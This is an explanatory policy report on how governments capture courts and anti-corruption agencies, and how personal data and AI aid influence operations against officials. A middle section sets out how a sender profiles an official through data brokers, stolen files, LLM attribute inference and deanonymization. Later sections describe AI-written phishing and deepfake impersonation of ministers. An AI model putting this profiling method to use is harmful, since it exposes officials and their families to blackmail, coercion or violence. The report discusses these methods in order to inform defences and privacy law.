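In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. Its first changes were to the Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws. Fidesz changed the rules so that it could nominate judges without the opposition's agreement, barred the court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget, and enlarged it from 11 judges to 15.

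From January 2012, Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 judges, many of them in senior posts. Parliament also created a National Office for the Judiciary, whose head had wide powers over the appointment of judges and court presidents. The governing party, Fidesz, chose Tünde Handó, the wife of one of its senior politicians, as the first head, so judges who wanted promotion now depended on its appointee.

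András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, criticised these changes in public. Parliament replaced his court with a new one, the Kúria, and ended his term three and a half years early.

Fidesz was still increasing its control over the justice system in 2025. ConstitutionNet's *Hungary’s 14th Constitutional Amendment* (2025) describes a change that removed the career requirements for prosecutor general and made it easier for government loyalists to become judges.

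In its last months in office, Orbán's government tried to end lawsuits without persuading any judge. In February 2026 it issued an emergency decree ordering courts to drop pending cases about the "solidarity levy", a payment that it collected from local councils. The judicial council challenged the decree, and the Constitutional Court annulled the relevant parts on May 6, more than three weeks after Orbán lost an election. Ruling against a defeated government takes less courage, though the timing does not prove that the court waited for the result.

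### Poland's judicial council and Disciplinary Chamber

The Law and Justice party took power in Poland in 2015. It lacked the votes to change the constitution, so it relied on ordinary laws. It first filled three seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had already filled.

A 2017 law changed Poland's National Council for the Judiciary, which nominates candidates for judgeships and promotions. Judges had previously chosen 15 of its 25 members, but the new law gave that choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The council, now mostly chosen by politicians, nominated the members of a new Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court, which could suspend other judges and cut their pay.

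Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in the city of Olsztyn, challenged this arrangement in 2019 by demanding to see which judges had supported the candidates for the new council. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40%, and he heard no cases for more than two years. Other judges could see from his case what they risked by making similar demands, even if nobody threatened them.

### What European courts could undo

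The Court of Justice of the European Union can order member states to repeal laws that break EU law, but its orders work best when they come before a government has filled the posts those laws left vacant. In November 2012, the court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully discriminated by suddenly lowering judges' retirement age. Hungary raised the age again, but by then other people held many of the senior posts, and few of the former court leaders got them back.

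Poland tried a similar change in 2018, lowering the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. The EU court issued an interim order within four months, and the judges returned to work before its final ruling. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights did not rule that Hungary had violated Baka's rights until 2016, more than four years after he lost his post, and he did not get the post back.

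Fines had a more limited effect. In July 2021 the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the work of the Disciplinary Chamber. Poland did not fully comply, so from October it owed €1 million a day, well under 1% of the Polish government's spending. The court halved the fine in April 2023. The European Commission deducted more than €500 million from Poland's EU payments. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but created another disciplinary body and left the judicial council under politicians' control.

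### Poland since 2023

A coalition led by Donald Tusk won Poland's 2023 election and promised to restore the courts' independence. Progress was slow because the president could veto its bills and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override him. Liberties (2025), a network of civil liberties groups, reported that the government had ended smear campaigns against judges and replaced court leaders in consultation with the judicial community, but had passed no law to restore independence. Liberties (2026) found no tangible change in the justice system in 2025.

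In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have let judges choose the council's judicial members again. The coalition then worked within the old law. The Sejm resolved to appoint only judges whom their peers had endorsed, and judges voted in April. On May 15 the Sejm appointed 13 judges from that vote and two whom opposition groups had selected. A European network of judicial councils had excluded the previous council because it was not independent of politicians, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026), and the new one wants to rejoin.

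This restored much of the council's independence in practice but not in law. A future majority could return to appointing loyalists without changing the statute. The council's legitimacy is also in dispute. The president's representative on it said it was still unsettled whether some of its members were properly chosen (Rzeczpospolita, *„To nie jest żadna nowa KRS”*, 2026).

Poland's government has ended all disciplinary cases brought against judges for the content of their rulings. But the president refused to promote 46 judges, saying they had questioned the country's legal order in past decisions. The government says most of them had done little more than sign public statements, including a call to obey EU court rulings.

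It is harder to decide what to do about the many judges whom the politicised council had nominated since 2018. Dismissing them all would violate the principle that governments may not remove judges at will. In March 2026 the EU court held that a flawed appointment is not enough to show that a judge lacks independence. The Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law, urged the government to repair the damage quickly but also to give every affected judge full individual guarantees. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers these two aims difficult to reconcile in practice.

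In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice questioned whether Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was independent, because of irregular appointments in 2015 and 2016. The Tribunal replied that the EU court had no jurisdiction over it. The Polish government refuses to publish the Tribunal's rulings, including one against the government's change to the random assignment of cases. In the first half of 2026 the Sejm elected seven new judges to the Tribunal, but by mid-July the president had sworn in only two.

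The coalition has weakened its case through its choice of judges. In September it elected the prime minister's "right-hand man" to the Tribunal, according to Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026). In *The Rule of Law a la Carte*, the conservative advocacy group ECLJ accuses the European Commission of judging Tusk more gently than his predecessors. The complaint has some force, since a government that ignores a court it considers illegitimate gives its successors an excuse to do the same. But the irregular appointments did happen, and Tusk's coalition did not make them.

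### Hungary since the 2026 election

On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament. Unlike Tusk, Magyar could change the constitution, because he had the same two-thirds majority that had allowed Orbán to capture the courts.

According to Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, the constitutional amendment that Hungary's parliament passed on July 13 immediately ended the mandate of President Tamás Sulyok. It also restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them from September 1. The Warsaw think tank OSW reports that one of the four was the court's president. Wahl adds that the amendment let the court review laws on public finances again and gave ordinary judges more influence over who leads the Kúria and the National Office for the Judiciary.

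The age limit predates Orbán's government, which abolished it, but the new majority still used a retirement rule to remove sitting judges, much as Orbán had in 2012. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had opposed Orbán's changes, accepts the age limit and the removal of some judges, but not using the limit to remove them at once. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) adds that the public had only five days to comment on the amendment.

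An essay on Verfassungsblog (2026) defends the amendment as an exceptional and temporary step towards a new constitutional order. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the removals perilous but necessary. The defence is plausible, because leaving Orbán's appointees in place would have let his choices constrain a parliament that voters had elected to reverse them. The defence would be stronger if the new rules also made it harder for Magyar to capture the courts.

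The amendment cuts the terms of Constitutional Court judges from 12 years to nine. If terms are evenly spread, a four-year parliament fills five of the 15 seats under 12-year terms, but six or seven under nine-year terms. That is still just short of the eight seats needed for a majority, unless the parliament also forces judges out early.

Orbán's majority elected András Zsolt Varga president of the Kúria in 2020 despite the judicial council's objections. In early December 2026, six members of the council asked Hungary's president to declare Varga unworthy of office and start his removal, which parliament could complete by a two-thirds vote (Portfolio, *Rendkívüli ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András*, 2026). The Kúria accused the council members of exceeding their powers (Mohos, *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak*, 2026).

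Hungary's new president, András Baka, lost the equivalent of Varga's job in 2012. He knows better than most what an improper removal looks like, but his history gives Varga's supporters an obvious reason to question his impartiality. The request came from judges, which makes it more credible than a demand from the government. Magyar undermined that credibility by calling Varga Orbán's "janissary" and "extended fist" (Haász, 2026, *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián*).

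### Mexico's elected judges

A 2024 constitutional reform in Mexico ended the terms of federal judges early and required voters to choose their replacements. On June 1, 2025, Mexicans elected all nine members of a smaller Supreme Court and hundreds of other federal judges. The reform left the remaining federal posts for a later election.

Committees named by the president, Congress and the judiciary screened the candidates for Mexico's judicial election. The ruling party, Morena, controlled the first two committees, and the judiciary's committee stopped work during a legal dispute. The ballots had long lists of unfamiliar names, and only about 13% of eligible voters took part. People across the country handed out printed guides showing which candidates to choose, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats were on them.

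Supporters of the reform argued, with some basis, that the old courts were corrupt and full of judges' relatives. But an election with so few voters favours whoever can organise them. It also lets a covert sender use AI to run a cheap campaign for a friendly candidate, which might be easier than persuading a hostile judge once she is in office.

The reform also created an elected disciplinary tribunal, whose decisions judges cannot appeal. As in Poland, a judge who angers the majority may therefore face discipline from people who owe their posts to that majority.

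### How much control a government needs

Judges can rule against the leader who appointed them. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the US Supreme Court unanimously ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings that led to his resignation, even though he had appointed three of the eight justices who took part. He could not dismiss the justices, cut their pay or have them disciplined, so they had little to fear from ruling against him.

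Polish judges had more to fear, yet many resisted. Some sent questions about their own independence to the EU's Court of Justice while the Disciplinary Chamber was suspending their colleagues. Hungary's judicial council also challenged the government several times before the 2026 election. A faction that has captured the top of a court system may still not control thousands of lower judges.

Protections for individual judges therefore still matter when a government has captured only some of the courts. A government that has won over the highest court but not the trial courts has good reason to pressure particular judges, as the smear campaigns in Hungary suggest. It may also influence which judge gets a case. In a European survey, 30% of Hungarian judges said that over the previous three years some cases had been assigned outside the rules to affect the outcome.

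AI could help a government finish bringing the courts under its control. A language model could rank judges by how often they rule for the state, just as it could list officers likely to refuse an order. A minister with power over promotions could use the ranking to decide whom to promote, without sending anyone a message. Without that power, the minister would have to use it to choose which judges to persuade or threaten, which would give people more chances to expose the attempt.

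### Anti-corruption agencies

A government that controls its country's courts may still face investigators who look for bribes. Many countries have therefore set up separate anti-corruption agencies, but these depend on other institutions for money, cooperation and courts to hear their cases.

Hong Kong created its Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974, after a British police commander under investigation fled the territory. Bribery was widespread among police officers, so the agency answered directly to the colonial governor instead of the police. In 1977 officers angry about its investigations stormed its offices. The governor granted an amnesty for most earlier offences but kept the agency, which later greatly reduced police corruption.

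The governor could let the agency pursue the police because he did not need their votes or money. This made the agency independent of the police, but not of the government. Urging voters to cast blank ballots became a crime in 2021, and the agency has since brought cases against people for that as well.

Singapore's Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau has little formal independence because it is part of the prime minister's office. If the prime minister blocks an investigation, the bureau's director may ask the president for permission to continue. The bureau has still investigated senior figures, including S. Iswaran, a former transport minister whom a court sent to prison in 2024. Its record depends heavily on leaders who want a clean government, and outsiders cannot easily tell which cases it has chosen not to pursue.

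Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, the KPK, began with much stronger legal powers. It had its own investigators and prosecutors, could tap phones without court permission, and helped jail ministers, governors and a speaker of parliament. In September 2019 parliament quickly passed a law that placed the KPK within the executive branch, turned its staff into civil servants and created a supervisory board. Students held large protests in which several people died, but the law took effect the following month.

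The change in employment status especially helped the KPK's opponents, because it required employees to take a civics test that asked about their political and religious views. In 2021 the agency dismissed 57 employees who had failed the test or refused further training, including some of its best-known investigators. Indonesia's score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where a lower score means more perceived corruption, fell from 40 out of 100 in 2019 to 34 in 2022. The fall is consistent with critics' warnings that the law would weaken the agency, though the index measures only perceptions and other causes may have contributed.

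### The nine days in Ukraine

Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies came much closer to losing their independence but recovered. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates senior officials, and a specialised prosecutor's office (SAPO) takes the cases to court. On July 21, 2025, the security service searched the homes of NABU employees and accused some of links to Russia. The next day, parliament gave the prosecutor general, a presidential appointee, power over both agencies' cases. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law that night, saying the agencies needed to be cleared of Russian influence.

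Thousands of people protested despite the war, and European governments warned that the law endangered Ukraine's bid for EU membership. On July 31 parliament voted 331 to 0 to restore the agencies' independence. In November NABU exposed an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million in the state nuclear power company. Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home.

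The case shows how politicians can abuse the response to foreign influence. The threat from Russian intelligence was real, but it also gave them a respectable reason to take control of people investigating their associates.

### What separates survival from capture

| | Protection in law | Outside leverage | Public protest | Leaders' interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1977 | Separate from the police | Little | Little at the time | Governor wanted a cleaner police force | Survived, with an amnesty |
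| Indonesia, 2019 | Strong, but an ordinary law could change it | Little | Large | Most parties wanted a weaker agency | Lost much of its independence |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Strong, but an ordinary law could change it | Very strong | Large | Politicians needed European support | Restored in nine days |
| Hungary, before 2026 | Set up by law, with limited access to data | Strong | Little about the agency | Government wanted EU money but not investigations | Survived with little effect |

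The last row concerns Hungary's Integrity Authority, which Orbán's government created in 2022 to help release EU money. The authority had trouble accessing official databases, and the government fully or partly agreed with only ten of the 42 recommendations in one of the authority's reports. In 2025 the authority referred four cases to prosecutors. The new government expanded its access to data in June 2026. By then prosecutors had charged the authority's president with abuse of office and forgery, and a petition for his removal went to court that month.

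Both Ukrainians and Indonesians protested, so protest alone does not explain the different results. Ukraine's protesters also had a foreign ally that could withhold support politicians needed. Indonesia's parliament had nothing similar to lose, and members from nearly every party had reason to fear the KPK, the country's anti-corruption agency. However, this compares only a few cases, and Ukraine's wartime dependence on foreign support is unusual.

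Conditions on outside money work best when someone can quickly check whether a government has met them. The EU could see at once whether Ukraine had repealed a law. It could also see that Hungary had created an Integrity Authority and strengthened its judicial council, but it could not so easily tell whether investigators and judges felt free to act. The Commission now has to decide again when to release Hungary's money. According to Wahl, about €16 billion is at stake. He cites the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who argue that the Commission paid Poland too soon after the 2023 election and should wait until Hungary applies its new laws.

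Elites may also protect independent institutions out of self-interest. The law scholar Tom Ginsburg argues that politicians who expect to lose power create strong courts as insurance. That would help explain why a party with a large, secure majority is the most dangerous to courts. If Magyar's party expects to lose an election one day, it has a good reason to limit its own powers now.

### What cross-country studies found

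In 2003 the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt compared 57 countries and found that judicial independence in practice was associated with faster economic growth, while independence in law was not. They measured independence in practice partly by how long judges actually stayed in office and whether their pay kept its value.

James Melton and Ginsburg found in 2014 that, among legal protections for judges, only the rules on selecting and removing them seemed to increase independence in practice, and that these rules worked in combination. This matches the cases above, where Nixon could choose justices but not remove them, whereas Orbán could do both.

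These studies cannot show that changing a rule would make a court independent. A country whose politicians already respect courts may be more willing to write strong protections into law, and prosperity may make independence easier to sustain. Researchers also have to rely partly on ratings by experts, who may judge a court by whether they like its rulings. The evidence on anti-corruption agencies is weaker still, because the best-known successes, Hong Kong and Singapore, are small, wealthy cities with capable administrations.

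### Which protections should come first

The evidence suggests that selection and removal should be protected together. Appointments should need support from outside the governing party, with a fallback if the parties cannot agree, so that a minority cannot leave a court empty. Changes to retirement ages, term lengths or the number of judges should apply only after the next election, so that the majority that passes them cannot be sure of filling the vacancies. Exceptions may be justified after a capture like Hungary's, but an outside body should then review each removal.

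Discipline and the assignment of cases come next, because a government can use them against judges it did not choose. Rules on gifts, private messages and online approaches are still worth having, and most countries can work on all of these at once. But if a government has to choose, training the judge in the licence case to recognise an AI-written approach should not take priority over making her hard to remove, because a minister who can replace her before she rules has little reason to approach her at all.

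## Officials' personal data and the making of profiles

Someone trying to influence a judge has more reason to study her if they cannot replace her. Several laws let officials hide some of their personal data, but most of these laws are meant to prevent violence rather than influence. Someone planning an attack needs different information from someone planning a persuasive message.

### How a sender builds a profile

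A profile usually starts with information that the official's job makes public. A judge's opinions show how she reasons, a senator's votes and speeches show where she might compromise, and asset declarations list investments and outside income. Social media posts reveal friends, interests and moods, and the GoLaxy documents suggest that a company can collect this information for much of a legislature.

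Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, supply much of the rest. They draw on property records, shops and phone apps. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought named records on American service members, some with health and financial details, for as little as 12 cents each. If location data shows the colonel's phone and his wife's at separate addresses every night, a sender can guess that they have separated.

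Other records are stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. The files included questionnaires in which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, foreign relatives and past drug use. The government had collected this information to find people's weaknesses, and the theft apparently gave it to a foreign service.

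Kellogg Insight's *Is AI mastering the art of persuasion?* identifies chatbot histories as another source of personal data, because people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant. It also suggests that age, sex and similar facts may be too broad to help a persuader much, and that records of what someone clicks on or writes are more informative.

### Traits inferred from public text

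An AI system can also guess facts that a person never stated. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, in which someone gives a language model a person's posts and asks it to predict a list of attributes, such as age, location and sex. Success is measured by how many predictions are right.

Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit users and reported that its first guess at a personal attribute was right about 85% of the time. They scored only attributes that human readers could also work out, so the figure overstates how often a model could guess an arbitrary fact. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that software for removing the names of people and cities does little to remove indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies the city.

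A pseudonym is also weak protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that publicly available language models are enough to link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale. The researchers doubt that AI companies could block this, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. If the judge in the licence case discusses her divorce on a forum under another name, a sender may be able to connect the posts to her.

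Profiles built this way contain mistakes. If each guess has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, a profile of four guesses is entirely correct only about half the time. A senator's posts may also reveal more about the employee who writes them than about the senator.

### Physical danger and tailored influence

The laws that shield officials' data mostly cover information about where an official will be, which someone would need in order to kill her. They do less to protect information about what she believes, wants or fears, which could be used to change her decision.

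| Information | Use in an attack | Use in influence | Do laws on officials' addresses cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | High | Low alone, but it helps match records to the right person | Yes |
| Personal phone number | Some | Allows direct contact | Usually |
| Location history | High | Can reveal an affair, an illness or a separation | Seldom |
| Debts, health and family troubles | Low | Basis for inducement or blackmail | Seldom |
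| Votes, rulings and speeches | Low | Basis for tailored argument | No, because the public needs them |

### The Daniel Anderl Act

In July 2020 a disgruntled lawyer went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. He had found the address through people-search sites, which sell contact details to anyone who looks up a name.

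Congress responded with the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, which negotiators attached to a defence bill in December 2022, according to Roll Call's *Judicial security measure catches ride on defense policy bill* (2022). The Act lets federal judges demand that businesses and most individuals stop posting personal information about them and their families. While the Act was still a bill, RCFP, an American press freedom group, noted that data brokers would face a stricter rule against knowingly selling or trading the information, and warned that the bill would obstruct reporting on judges. The final Act, however, exempts news stories.

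The Act is in force, but it does not bind state agencies, and brokers get many addresses from local property records. It authorised grants to help states and local governments remove judges' details from their websites. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, members of Congress requested $10 million for these grants in the 2026 budget. The FBA, an association of lawyers who practise in federal courts, still included funding for the Act among its requests to Congress in its *Capitol Hill Day 2026 Resource Materials* (2026).

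### The fight over Daniel's Law

New Jersey's Daniel's Law, from 2020, protects judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families. After a valid request, a business has ten business days to stop disclosing a home address or unpublished phone number. If it fails, it owes at least $1,000 per violation.

Most of the litigation comes from Atlas Data Privacy, a company that sends these requests for subscribers and sues businesses that ignore them. It had about 19,000 subscribers, according to a question that a federal appeals court sent to the state's highest court, published by New Jersey Courts. A business that ignored requests from all of the subscribers would owe at least $19 million. Data brokers argue that the law violates the First Amendment because it punishes them for publishing true information.

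On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a business can owe damages under Daniel's Law even if it was not careless (Wildstein, 2026, *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault*). It left the constitutional question to the federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, which has refused to pause the underlying lawsuits while it considers the challenge. First Amendment experts told Law360 that the state court's ruling had probably doomed the law (*NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*). In April, a federal trial court had upheld the law even against a Democratic fundraising company (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*).

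Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version on October 27. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure*, explains that officials there could sue a business without first asking it to remove their data and without showing that it knew it was doing wrong. New Jersey's law is easier to defend because it requires a request, but it also doesn't require officials to show that the business knew it was doing wrong. More than a dozen other states have similar laws.

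*Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) defends such laws against the free speech objection. The case for them is strongest when they regulate bulk sales of addresses, which contribute little to public debate. It is weaker when they apply to journalists, and West Virginia's law had no exemption for news reporting.

### Minnesota after the 2025 shootings

On June 14, 2025, a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband at their home. State senator John Hoffman and his wife were also shot at home but survived. According to court documents cited by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, the man accused of the attacks used people-search sites to find the addresses. Ding (2025) reported for the Associated Press that lawmakers in several states moved within days to delete their addresses from online directories.

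Minnesota's legislature passed broader protections in 2026. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Campaign Finance Law Adds New Home Address Privacy Protections* explains that the law makes candidates' street addresses private in certain filings and sometimes protects their immediate families. According to AM 1280 The Patriot's *Walz signs bipartisan bill shielding election-related addresses in Minnesota*, the state's campaign finance board must also redact reports it has already published.

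These changes cover government documents, but the gunman reportedly used commercial sites. A general privacy law separately lets Minnesotans ask companies to delete their data. Its main author, state representative Steve Elkins, said he would send deletion requests to a long list of brokers (IAPP's *A view from DC*). Each official must make the requests, and legislators who have never thought of themselves as targets may not bother.

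### Sales to foreign governments

Two federal measures deal more directly with influence. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The ban covers data on health, finances, private messages and precise location, among other things, and applies even to a single record. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

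The Justice Department's rule on bulk data covers more kinds of business deal, including some employment and investment agreements. It has been fully in effect since October 6, 2025, according to White & Case (2026), and applies to six countries, including China and Russia. Jenner & Block's *Myth Busters* notes that foreign influence is one of the threats the rule addresses. Individuals who criminally violate the rule face up to 20 years in prison (Bloomberg Government's *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force*).

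The rule generally applies only when the data covers a minimum number of people. But it sets no minimum for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent federal employees, including soldiers. The rule would therefore protect an American colonel more than a state judge.

Neither measure stops a foreign service from copying public posts, stealing files or buying data through a front company that the seller does not recognise. They also do not restrict domestic senders, so the rival broadcaster could still buy a file on the judge.

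### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

In the largest experiment, personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI systems. Some systems were given the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Others were trained on such data plus nine facts such as age, sex and party. Without personal data, conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point.

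That is an improvement of about a twentieth. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, reports that each checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. Personalisation therefore had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The commentary adds that a separate study by Lin and colleagues detected no benefit from personalisation.

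Smaller studies give a mixed picture:

- In research described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), opposing arguments moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and personalised messages did no better than one generic message.
- *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) sent parents AI-written letters about climate change. Neither the personalised nor the generic letters significantly changed support for climate policies or willingness to donate.
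- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a faulty profile can be worse than none.

In one experiment, GPT-4, given personal data about its opponent, had 81.7% higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites this figure as evidence that personalisation is powerful. But the figure compares an AI system with people, so it does not show how much the personal data contributed.

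The small effects may not apply directly to officials. A determined sender could collect much more on one judge than the nine facts and short statement used in the experiment. The AI systems without personal data could also adapt to what participants said during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the value of knowing things in advance. That knowledge may matter more in a letter or legal brief, which can't adapt to the reader's responses.

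The studies also mostly measured effects on opinions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on people's opinions poorly predicted its effect on whether they signed. The most effective version, which let the AI choose among several techniques as it talked, raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 16.2 for the version that concentrated on facts about the issue. Personal data might therefore matter more for getting the senator to act than for changing her mind, but these experiments did not test that.

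### Where a profile helps a sender most

Personal data appears to help more with deception. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personalisation. Participants rated the most personalised emails 7.6 points more convincing, on a 100-point scale, than the least personalised. Among people who would not open the link, each extra level of personalisation made them more likely to delete the email instead of reporting it. A security team would hear about fewer of the most dangerous messages as a result. Participants were judging emails in a study, so officials might be more or less careful with real ones.

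No comparable experiment covers inducement or blackmail, but both depend on personal data. The security company can send the senator a good argument without knowing anything about her family, but it has to know that her son needs a job before it can offer him one. Anyone threatening to release his medical records must have them or convincingly pretend to.

Shielding officials' personal data should therefore protect them better against bribes, blackmail and impersonation than against tailored arguments. It is also more practical against the first three, because the best material for tailoring an argument is in rulings and speeches that have to stay public.

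The laws would need to cover different data, however, because hiding the senator's address does little to conceal that her son is unemployed. A ban on selling anyone's health, financial and location data would also protect her relatives and staff. After the Minnesota shootings, privacy advocates made a similar case for covering all Americans, according to Roll Call's *Worried about political violence, some want to scrub home addresses* (2025).

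A New Jersey law bans the sale of precise location and other sensitive data (MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans Sale Of Precise Location Data* (2026)). It took effect in June 2026, but the state has delayed enforcing its registration requirement for brokers until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. Greenwood (2026) reports in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* that companies that sell voter data to campaigns are pressing for changes.

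### How well removal services work

Officials can pay a company to request the deletion of their personal data. Consumer Reports tested seven such services in 2024 by checking volunteers' entries on 13 people-search sites. After four months, the services had removed about 35% of the entries. The best service removed 68%, slightly less than the 70% removed when people filled in the sites' forms themselves.

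Partial removal gives limited protection, because someone looking for an address needs to find it only once. If ten sites list a judge and a service removes the entry from seven, an AI agent can still search the other three in seconds. Sites may also relist the judge when they next copy public records. Removal probably works better against a sender who wants a full profile, since each missing record leaves a gap, but the test did not measure that.

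### What the public loses

Home addresses help the public check whether officials follow the rules. In December 2024 a judge voided Curtis Johnson's election to the Minnesota House after finding that he did not live in the district. Eden Prairie Local News cites the case as a reason to keep addresses public. In *The Price of Fear*, Devine (2026) argues that Daniel's Law has made New Jersey's property records less open and shields a growing group of government employees from scrutiny. Two state senators want to extend the law to judges and police officers from other states.

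The public can often learn what it needs without an official's street address. In 2025 New Jersey's highest court held that Daniel's Law could stop the journalist Charlie Kratovil from publishing the address of New Brunswick's police director, who lived about two hours from the city. Kratovil could still name the town, which was enough to show readers how far away the director lived. For legislators, an election office could verify that a candidate lives in the district and publish only the result, though voters would then have to trust the office. The Minnesota House of Representatives reports that it adopted an amendment to let leaders of each major party see the hidden addresses, which would let a candidate's opponents check residency themselves.

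Asset declarations involve a harder trade-off, because voters need to know which shares a senator owns, but someone trying to influence her can use the same information to work out what would make her richer. A legislature can leave out account numbers, street addresses and children's names without weakening the declaration. It should still publish shareholdings, because most voters couldn't find them any other way, and leaving them out often wouldn't stop someone with money from discovering them.

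## Impersonated officials and invented constituents

A sender can also use a profile to learn whom an official trusts, and AI makes it easy to imitate those people. To judge whether a message is authentic, an official has to check both that the named person sent it and that this person holds the view it attributes to them. A caller who poses as the colonel's general fails the first check. A letter that puts a real voter's name to an opinion she never expressed fails both. A letter she asks an AI system to write is still authentic if she agrees with it and sends it herself.

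### Fake ministers and hijacked accounts

In September 2024 the office of Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. On the video call that followed, the man looked and sounded like Kuleba, whom Cardin had met before. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophistication of AI-Backed Operation Targeting Senator Points to Future of Deepfake Schemes*, the caller then demanded to know whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and asked about the coming election. Cardin's team ended the call and checked with the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

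People briefed on the FBI's investigation said Russia could be responsible and might have wanted a quote for propaganda, according to Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*. The caller's strange questions exposed him, rather than any flaw in the picture, so an impostor with better questions might have gone undetected for much longer.

The next well-known case, in June 2025, was cruder. Someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of the five, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official as saying that the attempts had failed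 and were "not very sophisticated".

The FBI had warned a month earlier about AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior officials. Its second warning, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traces the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors typically raise a subject the target knows well, then quickly move the conversation to an encrypted app. Some have offered a meeting with the president or hinted at a seat on a company's board. Most seem to want money, information or access to accounts, and neither warning describes an attempt to change an official decision.

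Impostors staged more elaborate deceptions in 2026. In Singapore, a businessman received a WhatsApp message from a supposed cabinet secretary inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a fake Zoom briefing that also featured the president and Canada's foreign minister. A deepfake of Wong closed the meeting by acknowledging the businessman's attendance. A supposed lawyer then persuaded the businessman to transfer money, and he lost at least S$4.9 million, according to the OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonation of Japanese Defense Minister Prompts Warning* (2026) reports that callers in Japan posed as the defence minister's secretary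 and connected people to deepfake video calls with the minister.

An impostor can also take over a real account. German politicians received messages from a fake Signal support team asking them to enter a PIN or scan a code. *Germany suspects Russia of Signal phishing attacks targeting politicians* (Issel and Dom, 2026) cites media estimates that the attackers took over at least 300 accounts belonging to political figures. The attackers could then read the owners' messages and write to their contacts in their name. The targets included two government ministers and military personnel, according to *Germany suspects Russia is behind Signal phishing that targeted top officials* (The Star, 2026). Germany suspects Russia, which has repeatedly denied involvement in such attacks.

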